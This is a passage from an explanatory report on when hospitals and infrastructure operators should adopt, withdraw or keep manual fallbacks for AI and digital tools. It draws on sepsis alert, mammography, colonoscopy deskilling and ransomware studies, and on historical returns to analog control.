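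By August 2025, 95 healthcare organizations with a total of 731 hospitals were using the new version, while more than 100 organizations used the original. Those still using the original have a strong case for withdrawing it, whether or not they adopt the new one. Neither study measured whether the new version saves lives.

### When false alarms outweigh the benefit

An imaginary hospital can show how false alarms turn a useful tool into a harmful one. As in the earlier example, nurses catch 35 of 50 sepsis cases a year in time with paper charts and 42 with the alert tool. The wards treat 10,000 patients a year, and the tool alerts staff at most once per patient. It raises six false alarms for each true one, or 252 a year.

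The hospital also needs to estimate how much harm each kind of error does. Suppose a late diagnosis causes death or lasting injury in one patient in five who would otherwise have recovered. Catching the seven extra cases in time would then prevent 1.4 deaths or lasting injuries a year. Suppose also that one false alarm in 300 causes equally serious harm, because a nurse leaves another patient at a bad moment or a patient reacts badly to unnecessary antibiotics. Now suppose the number of false alarms doubles, perhaps because a new illness spreads or the hospital lowers the alert threshold.

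| | Before | After false alarms double |
|---|---|---|
| Extra sepsis cases caught in time | 7 | 7 |
| Serious harms prevented | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| False alarms | 252 | 504 |
| Serious harms caused by false alarms | 0.84 | 1.68 |
| Net serious harms prevented | 0.56 | −0.28 |
| Patients the tool classifies correctly | 97% | 95% |

After the change, the hospital would be safer with paper charts, even though the tool catches as many sepsis cases as before and still classifies 95% of patients correctly. The break-even point is 420 false alarms a year, or ten for each true one. The two counts from Boston, six and 24 false alarms for each true one, fall on either side of that ratio, so whether the tool appears worth using could depend on how a hospital counts alerts.

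The result depends heavily on the harm from each false alarm, which is also the hardest figure to measure. If only one false alarm in 3,000 caused serious harm, the tool would be worth using as long as it produced no more than 4,200 false alarms a year. The table's figures also apply only if nurses answer every alarm. If nurses start to ignore some, they will be interrupted less but will also miss some real cases.

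### Breast cancer screening in Sweden

The best evidence for adopting AI comes from mammography. Swedish screening programs normally have two radiologists read each mammogram. The MASAI trial compared AI-supported screening with this process, the one it would replace, by randomly assigning 105,934 women to one or the other. The AI system rated each mammogram's risk and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist then read each low-risk mammogram, and two read each high-risk one.

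*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reported the final results. Screening with AI found 80.5% of the cancers that doctors diagnosed at screening or in the following two years, compared with 73.8% for standard screening. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of women who did not have cancer. Women screened with AI had 1.55 cancers per 1,000 between screenings, 12% fewer than the 1.76 with standard screening, but the difference was not statistically significant.

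The researchers designed the trial to check that AI did not increase cancers found between screenings by more than 20%. The results are compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise, so AI narrowly passed. The trial does not establish that AI reduces these cancers, although ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) reports a 12% reduction as a finding.

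Radiologists found 338 cancers at screening in the AI group and 262 in the standard group, but only 11 fewer cancers appeared between screenings in the AI group (82 compared with 93). If all 76 additional cancers found at screening would otherwise have appeared within two years, the fall should have been much larger. Chance could explain part of the gap. The rest of the gap probably reflects cancers that would have surfaced later, when treatment might have been harder, or that would never have caused any trouble, in which case treating them harms the woman. Sánchez notes that the trial measured neither deaths from breast cancer nor this kind of overdiagnosis. It is somewhat reassuring that AI improved the detection of invasive cancers but not of *in-situ* cancers, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue and are more likely to be harmless.

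In an interim analysis of about 80,000 women, AI cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%. Radiologists are in short supply, so a screening program that declines AI may also lose the chance to use their time on other patients. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, many Swedish regions have begun to adopt the method.

Other programs can't assume the same results. The trial used one AI system and one type of mammography machine in one country, and its radiologists were moderately to highly experienced. A program that normally has only one radiologist read each mammogram would also be replacing a different process, so it would probably save less work. The trial doesn't show how many more cancers such a program would find.

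AI has also helped in colonoscopy. In a trial of 685 patients that Sánchez describes, doctors with AI found precancerous growths in 54.8% of colonoscopies, compared with 40.4% for doctors without it. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* pooled 23 studies and found that doctors with AI were slightly more accurate overall, but the difference was not statistically significant. The case for AI in breast screening therefore rests mainly on a large trial of that use, not on a general advantage in reading scans.

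### Why a person with AI can do worse than AI alone

Hospitals often present a doctor's review as the safeguard on an AI tool. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. It measured results with Hedges' *g*, roughly the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual results. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.23).

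One set of experiments shows how this happens. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with AI 69%. People overruled the AI on some reviews, and on balance this made the results worse. When the task was to identify birds, AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 81%, and people with AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

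An organization that now relies on people to find fake reviews would improve from 55% to 69% accuracy by giving them the AI, even though the AI alone would reach 73%. The comparison with AI alone matters for adoption mainly when an organization could let the AI work by itself, which law, ethics or safety may rule out.

The pattern has persisted with newer systems. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyze 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI still did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53), but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (*g* = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because most experiments never tested the AI alone. The researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work, so some errors probably remain.

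The two analyses differ on whether people who are better than the AI gain from using it. In the older experiments, they did. In the newer ones, people gained a lot when the AI was better than they were, but not when they were better. A hospital whose specialists already outperform a tool shouldn't assume that using it will improve their results.

People can also go wrong by counting the same evidence twice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows mathematically that AI advice can make decisions worse when people treat it as independent of what they already know. Suppose a doctor thinks a patient has a 10% chance of sepsis, or odds of 1 to 9, then sees a fever that multiplies those odds by five. The odds are now 5 to 9, a probability of about 36%. The alert tool then warns of sepsis because of the same fever. If the doctor treats the warning as new evidence of equal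 strength, the odds rise to 25 to 9, or about 74%, although the doctor has learned nothing new. The original Epic model may have led doctors to make this mistake if its scores partly reflected what they already suspected.

In a 2024 trial, 50 doctors worked from written descriptions of patients, and half of the doctors could use GPT-4, a large language model. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the doctors with the model scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and the others 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. Sánchez reports that the model alone scored 92%, so the doctors with GPT-4 had access to better answers but largely failed to use them. The trial can't show how the model would do with a confused patient on a ward, though, because someone else had already collected and written down the facts of each case.

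In other cases, people follow AI when they shouldn't. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) tested trainee doctors on simulated breast-imaging cases in which the AI's risk estimate was wrong. In 19.4% of the cases that the trainees had classified correctly, they still changed the treatment plan to follow the AI. A doctor who signs off on an AI's recommendation is therefore a weaker safeguard than one who makes a judgement before seeing it.

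A doctor and an AI system can still complement each other when they make different mistakes. *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence* (Damar and Yaman, 2026) compared one emergency doctor with a commercial AI system on chest X-rays from 920 patients. Each found some abnormalities that the other missed, so combining their findings caught more, but it also produced more false alarms. Combining them helps patients only if a missed abnormality does enough harm to justify the extra scans that false alarms lead to.

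Dividing a task between people and AI may be better than having both do all of it. Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2026 that combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although they warn that this may reflect other features of those experiments. The Swedish mammography trial divided the work by having the AI decide which images needed a second radiologist.

### What hospitals dropped and adopted in 2026

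Nebraska Medicine, an Omaha health system, ended a pilot in 2026 in which AI helped with its cancer registry, a database of patients' diagnoses and treatment. Bruce (2026), in *The pilot we killed*, reports that the tool's accuracy peaked near 80%. If that means one entry in five was wrong, and nothing marked which ones, staff would have to check every entry against the patient's file. That could take almost as long as doing the work by hand. Any errors they missed could also mislead researchers who use the registry.

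The decision doesn't seem to come from a general reluctance to use AI, since Nebraska Medicine has built and deployed 25 generative AI tools, according to healthsystemCIO's *Nebraska Medicine's Hasselberg Says Foundation Models Have Leveled the Playing Field* (2026). An organization that runs many AI tools is better placed to recognize one that isn't good enough, which makes its decision to stop more convincing. Still, 80% is a poor score only if the registry's staff do better, so the figure needs to be compared with theirs.

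Other health systems gave up AI tools for reasons that had little to do with safety. Bruce (2026), in *8 healthcare AI tools CIOs regret buying*, reports that technology leaders dropped tools because patients ignored them or because Epic's software had made them redundant. The tools included a virtual navigator at Baptist Health and AI fall-detection cameras at Renown. Where Epic's software replaced a tool, the hospital may still be using AI for the same job.

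After a pilot, by contrast, Duke Cancer Institute is extending an AI agent that answers patients' phone calls to all eight of its North Carolina sites (Hughes, 2026, *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line*). In the pilot, the share of calls that went directly to triage nurses fell by nearly two thirds, which saved nurses a lot of time. Whether patients are as safe depends on what happened to callers who needed a nurse urgently, such as someone with a fever during chemotherapy. A fair comparison would count how many of them waited too long with the agent and how many did when every call went to a busy nurse.

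### What a local trial has to measure

A hospital deciding whether to adopt an AI tool should first measure its present process. It needs to know how many cases staff catch, how late they catch them, how many false alarms they raise, and how results differ at night and on weekends. Without these figures, it can't tell whether a tool with 80% accuracy or a 60% detection rate would do better or worse than the present process.

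The hospital can then run the tool silently on its own patients, as the hospitals near Boston did and as Finlayson and colleagues suggest for new settings, so that a bad alert puts no patient at risk. It should count every alert that staff would have received, and count separately the cases that staff had not already begun to treat. At Michigan the second count was 183, compared with 843 cases that the model had flagged correctly.

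A silent run can't show how people will respond, so the next stage is to let some staff use the tool and compare them with staff who don't. Choosing the wards at random, or switching wards over one at a time in random order, makes it less likely that some other difference explains the results. The hospital should record how often staff follow the tool when it is wrong, how much time they spend on false alarms, and what happens to their other patients in the meantime. It should also track deaths and serious complications, since an earlier alert may not lead to better treatment.

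Many hospitals are too small to prove a benefit this way. In the imaginary hospital, the tool raises the share of sepsis cases that staff catch in time from 70% to 84%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance, the hospital would need about 140 sepsis patients in each group. With 50 cases a year, that would take more than five years. It would do better to pool its results with other hospitals or use a large published trial to estimate the benefit. It can use its own trial to measure false alarms, which are common enough to count within months.

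Before the trial, the hospital should decide which results would make it adopt the tool, restrict it or drop it. Otherwise, people who have spent months on the project will be tempted to explain away a poor result. The hospital also needs someone with the authority to turn the tool off during the trial if patients are coming to harm.

An organization has to keep measuring a tool after adopting it, because a tool that passed its trial can get worse when the patients, equipment or software change. Finlayson and colleagues recommend a committee that watches for such changes and makes it easy for staff to report problems. In Michigan, nurses' complaints about the number of alerts were the first sign that something had changed, so a hospital should track alerts per patient as well as accuracy, which takes longer to establish.

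Deciding whether to withdraw a tool requires the same comparison, but records from before the tool arrived may be a poor guide to how staff would manage without it now. Patients may have changed, and staff may have lost some of their skill at working unaided. Unless the tool is already doing serious harm, the hospital can switch it off on a few wards for a set period, give the nurses there the paper charts they would use if it were withdrawn, and count the cases they catch.

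## Can an organization go back to manual or mechanical methods?

Organizations have gone back to older methods many times, some by choice and others because an attack left them without computers. Nearly all of these cases involved earlier digital technology, such as voting computers, touchscreens and software that controls power grid breakers. Much of what they show also applies to AI, because people forget skills and companies scrap old equipment whichever kind of computer takes over the work. A hospital that switches off an AI alert tool, for example, needs nurses who can still spot sepsis from a paper chart.

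The main difference is that a grid operator who loses the control software has to work a switch by hand, while a doctor who loses an AI tool has to make a judgement that the tool had been making or shaping. Direct evidence on losing such a tool is recent and comes mostly from colonoscopy.

### Returns by choice

In 2006 the great majority of Dutch voters used voting computers. That October a campaign group called Wij vertrouwen stemcomputers niet ("We do not trust voting computers") showed that someone left alone with the most common model for a few minutes could replace its vote-counting chips. The machines also gave off radio signals that could reveal how a person had voted. The government barred one type of machine before that November's election, and in 2008 it went back to paper ballots and red pencils. Towns lost the money they had spent on machines, and poll workers had to count by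 hand late into the night.

Germany stopped using similar machines for a different reason. About two million people had voted on them in the 2005 federal election. In March 2009 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that ordinary citizens must be able to check the essential steps of an election without expert knowledge, which these machines did not allow. The court let the 2005 result stand because nobody had shown that the machines miscounted.

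Neither country had found fraud, but both accepted a slower count to get a process that is hard to corrupt on a large scale, since changing thousands of paper ballots takes many people. Going back was unusually easy because voters already knew how to mark a ballot, most German districts had never stopped using paper, and officials knew the date of the next election, so they could print ballots and recruit counters in advance.

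The US Navy acted after the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with a tanker near Singapore in August 2017, killing ten sailors. The crew controlled the ship's steering and engines from touchscreens. Shortly before the collision, they tried to move control of the throttles to a second station and unknowingly moved the steering there too. The helmsman reported that the ship had lost steering. Another sailor tried to slow the ship, but the settings for the two propellers were not linked, so only one slowed and the ship turned into the tanker's path.

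In 2019, the Navy announced that it would replace the touchscreen throttles on its destroyers after crews said they wanted physical throttles back. *The Limits to Digitalization* (2022), a presentation from the Austrian security research center SBA Research, includes this among many cases in its argument for keeping analog controls. Sailors can see and feel where two levers are set, but the levers still send their signals through the ship's computers. The Navy replaced the part that sailors touch and kept the digital system behind it.

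Levers alone might not have prevented the collision. The US National Transportation Safety Board mainly blamed the Navy's poor oversight, which had left the crew with too little training and inadequate procedures. The steering was also in "backup manual," which was still a computer mode and let one station take control from another by accident. An organization whose emergency plan says "switch to manual" should check whether the manual mode runs on the same computers.

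In 2015, years after dropping the subject, the US Naval Academy resumed teaching future officers to navigate by the stars as a backup to satellite navigation, because satellite signals can fail and an enemy can jam them. The training takes only a few hours of class time per student. In skilled hands, a sextant gives a ship's position to within a mile or two, compared with a few yards for GPS, and it needs a clear sky and a visible horizon. That is good enough for crossing an ocean but not for entering a harbor in fog. An officer who had only a few hours of classes probably also couldn't do it under pressure years later.

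### Restoring Ukraine's power by hand

On December 23, 2015, attackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian distribution companies. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by the security training organization SANS and the North American electricity industry's information-sharing center, E-ISAC, reports that the attackers got into the companies' office networks through infected email attachments and stole passwords. They probably spent six months or more learning how the systems worked, then opened the breakers with the operators' own control software.

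The attackers also tried to slow the recovery. They ruined the devices that connected substations to the control rooms, erased software, and flooded one company's call center with thousands of calls so that customers could not report outages. The companies had automated enough of the grid for the attackers to black it out remotely. But the substations still had manual controls from the Soviet era, and crews used them to restore power within six hours, Behr and Sobczak report in *Utilities Look Back To The Future For Hands-On Cyberdefense* (2016).

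Getting back to normal took far longer. More than two months later, the sites were still running "under constrained operations," according to NDTV. Joe Weiss, a control-systems specialist, wrote in Control Global's *What would a cyber attack mean to control system recovery* that operators were still running the grid by hand after more than four months, even though the attack had not damaged any major equipment. Weiss also describes an American utility that took about four months to recover from an attack on its control software and had to keep staff at its substations in the meantime.

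Operating substations by hand for months takes a lot of people. One of the three Ukrainian companies lost 30 substations. Keeping one person at a substation around the clock takes 168 hours of work a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each. Thirty substations would need 126 people, before allowing for holidays and illness. A company that has cut its field staff because it can operate everything from a control room might manage this for a weekend but not for four months.

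### Norsk Hydro's weeks without computers

On March 19, 2019, *ransomware*, which locks files until the victim pays, spread through the Norwegian aluminum company Norsk Hydro. *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues, 2022) reports more than 20,000 affected systems at 160 sites. Hydro refused to pay, shut down its computer network, and kept operating. Staff got paper manuals out of filing cabinets, asked retired colleagues for help, and worked by hand for weeks.

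Hydro's businesses that produce raw materials, primary metal, rolled products and energy kept output close to normal through laborious manual procedures, according to the company. The worst-hit business, Extruded Solutions, which presses aluminum into shapes, was producing 70–80% of its usual output a week after the attack, and its Building Systems unit was almost at a standstill, according to Security Affairs' *Norsk Hydro estimates losses between $35M*. Extruded Solutions probably struggled more partly because a factory that works to customers' orders needs to know what each customer wants, whereas a smelter makes much the same metal every day. Hydro put the total cost at about 800 million Norwegian kroner, roughly $90 million at the time.

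The ransomware did not directly affect the systems that control Hydro's machinery, so staff mostly had to work without office systems and records. That is easier than running a furnace without its controller. The case is good evidence that a large manufacturer can keep operating without office computers, but weaker evidence that it could operate without its control systems.

Even so, losing the office systems can stop the physical work. In 2021 a ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel in the United States, did not affect the pipeline's own controls, but the company stopped pumping and took five days to restart. According to Jeffries and colleagues, the company was trying to contain the attack. SBA Research adds that it supposedly also depended on a billing system on the affected network. A fallback that covered only the pipeline's valves would not have replaced the billing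 system.

### Why engineers keep non-digital controls

Dan Geer, an American computer security analyst whom SBA Research quotes, argues that countries with a complete analog infrastructure have an advantage over those that "leapfrogged directly to full digitalization." The owners have already paid for the old equipment, so keeping it is fairly cheap, while rebuilding it in an emergency would be expensive. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, made a related case in *Surviving on a Diet of Poisoned Fruit* (2014) for giving up some of the benefits of digital systems in the most critical functions, by making the systems do less and by putting people or analog devices where an attacker on the network can't reach them.

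In 2007, researchers at Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research center, showed why a physical safeguard can matter more than a quick recovery. They used a computer program to open and close a diesel generator's circuit breakers out of step with the rest of the grid, and the resulting strain destroyed the generator. Operators can reload software within days or weeks, but replacing large equipment can take 9 to 18 months, according to Weiss.

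INL later developed a method called *consequence-driven, cyber-informed engineering*, which starts from the worst outcome and works backward. Conway summarizes its four steps in *When the Lights Go Out*. To illustrate them, suppose a water works wants to let an AI system set the chlorine dose.

1. **Identify what cannot fail.** The managers list the events that would kill people or ruin the company. A broken website is not on the list, but an overdose of chlorine in a town's water is.
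2. **Map how someone could reach it.** The engineers write down everything that can change the dose or hide a change. This includes the AI system, the pump's controller, the chlorine sensor, the laptop that a contractor plugs in for maintenance, and the supplier's remote connection.
3. **Work out the attacker's likeliest path.** They might conclude that an attacker would steal the contractor's password, speed up the pump, and freeze the sensor's reading so that operators noticed nothing.
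4. **Block the path.** The company could require better passwords, but an attacker might get around those. If the normal dose is 1 milligram per liter and the pump can deliver 10, the company could replace it with a pump that delivers 3 at full speed, if 3 is safe to drink.

The smaller pump is an example of inherently safer design, and it limits the damage whether the cause is an attacker, a faulty sensor or the AI system's own mistake. Such a limit may allow a company to use an AI system it would otherwise have to refuse.

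But a physical limit protects only against the danger the engineers had in mind. The smaller pump can't stop the AI system from adding too little chlorine, which could let bacteria spread, so someone would still have to test the water by hand. The method also takes a lot of work, and SBA Research recommends analog fallbacks only for the most critical processes.

Engineers have long used mechanical limits on other machines. SBA Research describes a device for spinning machines in which a weight on a spring moves outward as the machine speeds up. At a set speed, the weight trips a valve that releases the steam driving the machine. An attacker who controls every computer in the plant still can't change the spring remotely.

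In June 2019 the US Senate passed the Securing Energy Infrastructure Act as part of a defense bill. The act set up a two-year pilot program for the power grid to look for new kinds of vulnerability and test solutions, including "analog and nondigital control systems," according to Utility Dive. Congress also required the Department of Energy to report on the program's findings.

The published results say little about analog controls. Department of Energy's *Securing Energy Infrastructure Executive Task Force* lists four main products from the group that did the work:

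- a national strategy for building security into the design of energy systems
- a searchable table of more than 75 security standards
- a model design for the control networks of electricity companies
- a list of 20 categories of vulnerability

None of these is a test of analog equipment, and the department says its final report is still to come. Congress asked a good question, but the published work doesn't show how much safer analog controls would make the grid or how much the controls would cost to maintain.

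### The cost of keeping a fallback ready

An analog fallback is easy to cut because it costs money every year and appears to do nothing until someone needs it. An organization may also keep the manual switches but lose the people who know which one to turn first, or keep a written plan that nobody has tried.

Ray Parks, who worked for many years at Sandia National Laboratories, inspected power plants and refineries. In a 2016 message that Weiss quotes, he wrote that every one had claimed to have a manual backup plan. When he asked who would stand where, or when they had last tested the plan, he found that "their backup plan is a sham." Weiss reports the same experience. Their accounts are ten years old and don't say how many sites they cover, but both men had seen many plants firsthand.

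Norsk Hydro could call on retired employees because some of them had done the work before it was computerized. Fewer such people are available each year. Equipment presents a similar problem. SBA Research notes that some suppliers no longer sell analog products or spare parts for them, so a plant whose manual valves work today might be unable to repair them in five years.

An organization needs a working fallback to count on withdrawing AI easily or to follow CISA's advice to be able to return to manual control. The budget for an AI system should therefore include the yearly cost of keeping people able to work without it. If a hospital saves two nurses' salaries by adopting an alert tool but pays one nurse's salary to keep its paper charts usable, its net saving is one salary.

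### Whether doctors lose skill when they use AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for *adenomas*, growths that can turn into cancer, and removes them. AI tools mark suspicious areas on the doctor's screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied how doctors performed without AI after four Polish centers introduced such a tool at the end of 2021. The centers switched the AI on or off according to the date, so the same doctors still did some colonoscopies without it.

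In the three months before the centers introduced AI, doctors working without it found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months after, the rate was 22.4% in 648 colonoscopies done without AI. The fall of 6 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance, although the true fall could be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 points. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

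The study can't establish that AI caused the fall in adenoma detection. Poland suspended its national screening program on January 1, 2022, which left the centers free to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, up from 795, so the patients were somewhat different and the doctors may have been busier. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex and still found a decline, but they had no record of how long doctors spent looking. If doctors were hurrying, they might have missed more adenomas without losing any skill.

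The harm to patients is also uncertain. The number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy, the more dangerous kind, did not change.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The table compares this study with the Polish one. The Polish figures are the share of colonoscopies that found an adenoma, and the Norwegian figures are the share that found a growth of at least 5 millimeters, so the percentages are comparable only within each row.

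| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after its introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change in either Norwegian group between the first period and the last. AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it and made no clear difference to the experienced ones.

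Both studies may be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had given it up. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once the AI is gone. If so, a planned withdrawal could be safer than an unexpected outage, when doctors who are used to the tool suddenly have to work without it. But the less experienced doctors in the Norwegian trial were nearly two years into the study by the last period, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss of skill. Some of them also did very few colonoscopies in that period.

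*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 4,712 patients at a single Japanese center that had installed AI in half of its examination rooms. It also found no decline in adenoma detection over three years in the rooms without AI. As in Norway, three years of practice could have concealed some loss of skill.

The Polish figures also show how a hospital can misjudge the effect of withdrawing AI. In the second and third columns, AI seems to raise detection from 22.4% to 25.3%. In the first and second, detection was lower with AI than before the centers adopted it, although that difference could be due to chance. A center deciding whether to withdraw the tool should also check whether its doctors regain their skill with practice. Randomized trials may have the same problem if doctors in the comparison group have already grown used to AI,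 and Budzyń and colleagues suggest that they may have overstated its benefit.

### Pilots and the autopilot

Airlines faced this question decades before hospitals did. SBA Research notes that the US Federal Aviation Administration has recommended that pilots use autopilot less to keep up their skills. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator at different levels of automation. The pilots still scanned the instruments and controlled the aircraft fairly well by hand, even if they rarely practiced. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next, and recognizing that an instrument had failed.

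The simulator study tested only sixteen pilots, but its result is a useful warning for organizations that use AI, because much of the work AI takes over is like the part the pilots found hard. A nurse who has relied on an alert tool will still know how to take a patient's temperature, but may be slower to notice that a slightly raised temperature and a fast pulse together mean trouble. A drill that only checks whether staff can fill in the paper chart would miss this.

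### Deaths when hospitals lose their computers

Ransomware attacks show what can happen when a hospital suddenly has to work on paper. Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay (2026), in *Hacked to Pieces?*, linked a database of attacks on American hospitals to the records of patients on Medicare, the public insurance program mainly for people 65 and older. They studied patients who were already in the hospital when an attack began.

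Patients still in the hospital on any given day tend to be sicker than those who have already gone home, so a simple comparison would mislead. Neprash and colleagues measured the gap in death rates between these two groups at attacked hospitals and compared it with the same gap at similar, unattacked hospitals in the same state. The attacks raised the death rate by 1.27 percentage points, on an average of about 3.7%, according to their appendix. When the comparison hospitals were ones attacked later, the increase was 1.40 points. These increases amount to about 13 or 14 extra deaths for every 1,000 patients who were in the hospital when an attack began.

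The attacked hospitals also treated 17–24% fewer patients in the first week and recovered within three weeks, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026). An earlier version by McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay describes emergency nurses at a hospital in Silverdale, Washington, who reportedly called 911 for help because they could not cope with the number of patients. Without electronic records, staff may not know which drugs a patient takes or is allergic to, and they have to carry laboratory results by hand (SecureWorld, 2024).

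The earlier version found no similar rise in deaths within 30 days, so some of the patients who died in the hospital during an attack might have died soon afterward anyway. The study covers only patients on traditional Medicare, who are mostly elderly, and younger patients might do better.

These deaths are not an estimate of what happens when a hospital withdraws one AI tool. An attack can take away records, scans and laboratory systems all at once, with no time to prepare. A hospital can plan a withdrawal for a quiet week and keep everything else running. The two become more alike as a hospital connects AI to more of its work. If one system summarizes records, orders tests and ranks the patients waiting in the emergency room, losing it suddenly would be more like an attack.

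The researchers did not measure how well each hospital had rehearsed working on paper. Practice would plausibly have saved lives, but nobody has shown how many. The same research group has $2.4 million from the National Institutes of Health for a new study that will survey doctors at attacked hospitals about what helped them keep caring for patients (McDill, 2026, *New study to examine the effects of ransomware attacks*).

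### What a usable fallback needs

The hospital with the sepsis alert tool plans to use paper charts if the tool fails or if managers withdraw it. It should first work out how many staff that takes. Suppose a ward has 24 patients, and a nurse needs five minutes to measure and score each one. Doing this every four hours takes 12 hours of nursing time a day. If nurses already measure every patient by hand, the extra work is small. But if the hospital relies on bedside sensors and has cut its night staff, it has to know how it would cover the extra hours overnight.

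Staff also need drills under realistic conditions. Jeffries and colleagues recommend that industrial operators practice for losing control of the equipment and for losing the ability to monitor it. A hospital that tests its paper charts by switching the tool off on a few wards should include a night and a weekend. Having some days without AI may not be enough. After their centers adopted AI, the Polish doctors still did almost half of their colonoscopies without it, yet their detection in those procedures appeared to fall. Hospitals should therefore measure results during the drill and have someone ready to step in if a patient is at risk.

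Spare equipment has to be close at hand and independent of the system that failed. The attackers in Ukraine ruined devices that the companies needed for remote control, and Weiss points out that many control components are custom-built and can't be bought off the shelf. A water works might need a spare pump controller, hand tools for the valves and a chlorine test kit. A hospital needs thermometers and blood pressure cuffs that work without the network, and enough of them for every ward to use at once. Staff also have to be able to reach the equipment. During Facebook's outage in 2021, some employees reportedly could not get into buildings because the door system had failed too.

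Staff need records they can read without the system. Hydro's staff had manuals in filing cabinets. A hospital could print a one-page summary for each patient twice a day, with current drugs, allergies and recent test results. A summary could be up to 12 hours old, so staff would have to ask about any changes since then, and the hospital would have to protect the pages and later destroy them. If an AI system has been setting doses or priorities, the printout should also show its latest settings and the reasons for them, so that a nurse who takes over halfway through a treatment knows what the settings were meant to achieve.

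Finally, the organization needs a tested limit on how long it can work manually. Paper charts that work well for a 12-hour shift may fail in the second week, when nurses are tired and the stack of unfiled results has grown. A drill can show how quickly errors and overtime build up, so the hospital can set the limit before they become dangerous. It also has to decide what to do when it reaches the limit, such as canceling routine operations or sending patients elsewhere. In the ransomware study, nearby hospitals took in most of the displaced patients, and the researchers found no evidence of extra deaths there. Sending patients elsewhere depends on the neighbors' computers still working. If every hospital in the area rents its alert tool from the same company, one outage could leave them all on paper at once, so the hospital should ask its neighbors which systems they use before relying on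 their beds.

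## When does refusing AI increase the danger?

A hospital that keeps its paper charts usable can refuse an AI tool and still look after its patients, but it may become less safe if attackers improve while it waits. Mussington (2026) argues in *The Deferral Trap* that organizations overlook this danger, so caution about AI can compound their risk. Mussington ran the infrastructure security division of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, from 2021 to 2024 and is now a fellow of the Institute for Critical Infrastructure Technology, a think tank.

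### The case against waiting

Organizations that put off AI usually compare the risk of adopting it with a baseline that they assume will stay the same. Mussington thinks the baseline is getting worse, and gives four examples:

- Hackers linked to the Chinese state, known as Volt Typhoon, got into American infrastructure networks and positioned themselves to disrupt them later.
- Another group, Salt Typhoon, broke into communications systems on a huge scale, including systems connected with lawful wiretaps.
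- Hackers linked to Iran attacked industrial controllers that operators had left reachable from the internet.
- In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser and write working attacks on them. In one case it found and exploited a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD with no human help after the first prompt.

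SC Media's *The deferral trap* describes three ways waiting then adds risk. The first is a widening *capability gap*. Attackers adopt a useful tool as soon as it works, while a public agency waits for reviews and procurement, so the agency falls behind even if its defenses haven't weakened. The second is missing expertise, because people learn to check AI's output and notice its failures by using it. The third is lost influence, because governments and industry are writing the standards for AI in critical infrastructure now, and organizations that stay away leave that work to others. Mussington calls this a trap because an organization that waits in order to adopt AI responsibly loses the ability to do so. In the earlier waiting example, the delay cost D grows every month.

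Mussington wants organizations that adopt AI to use four safeguards. Suppose a hospital uses AI to watch its network for intruders. A person would have to approve any serious step, such as cutting off a ward's computers. Staff could trace each warning back to the records behind it. Patient data would stay on systems the hospital controls. The hospital would keep records of what the AI read and who approved its advice, even if its software or staff changed.

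These conditions make the argument more moderate than it first sounds. Mussington rejects both reckless deployment and "ungoverned deferral." A hospital that waits until the results of a named trial are out, and improves its defenses in the meantime, is not deferring in an ungoverned way.

### What AI has done for attackers

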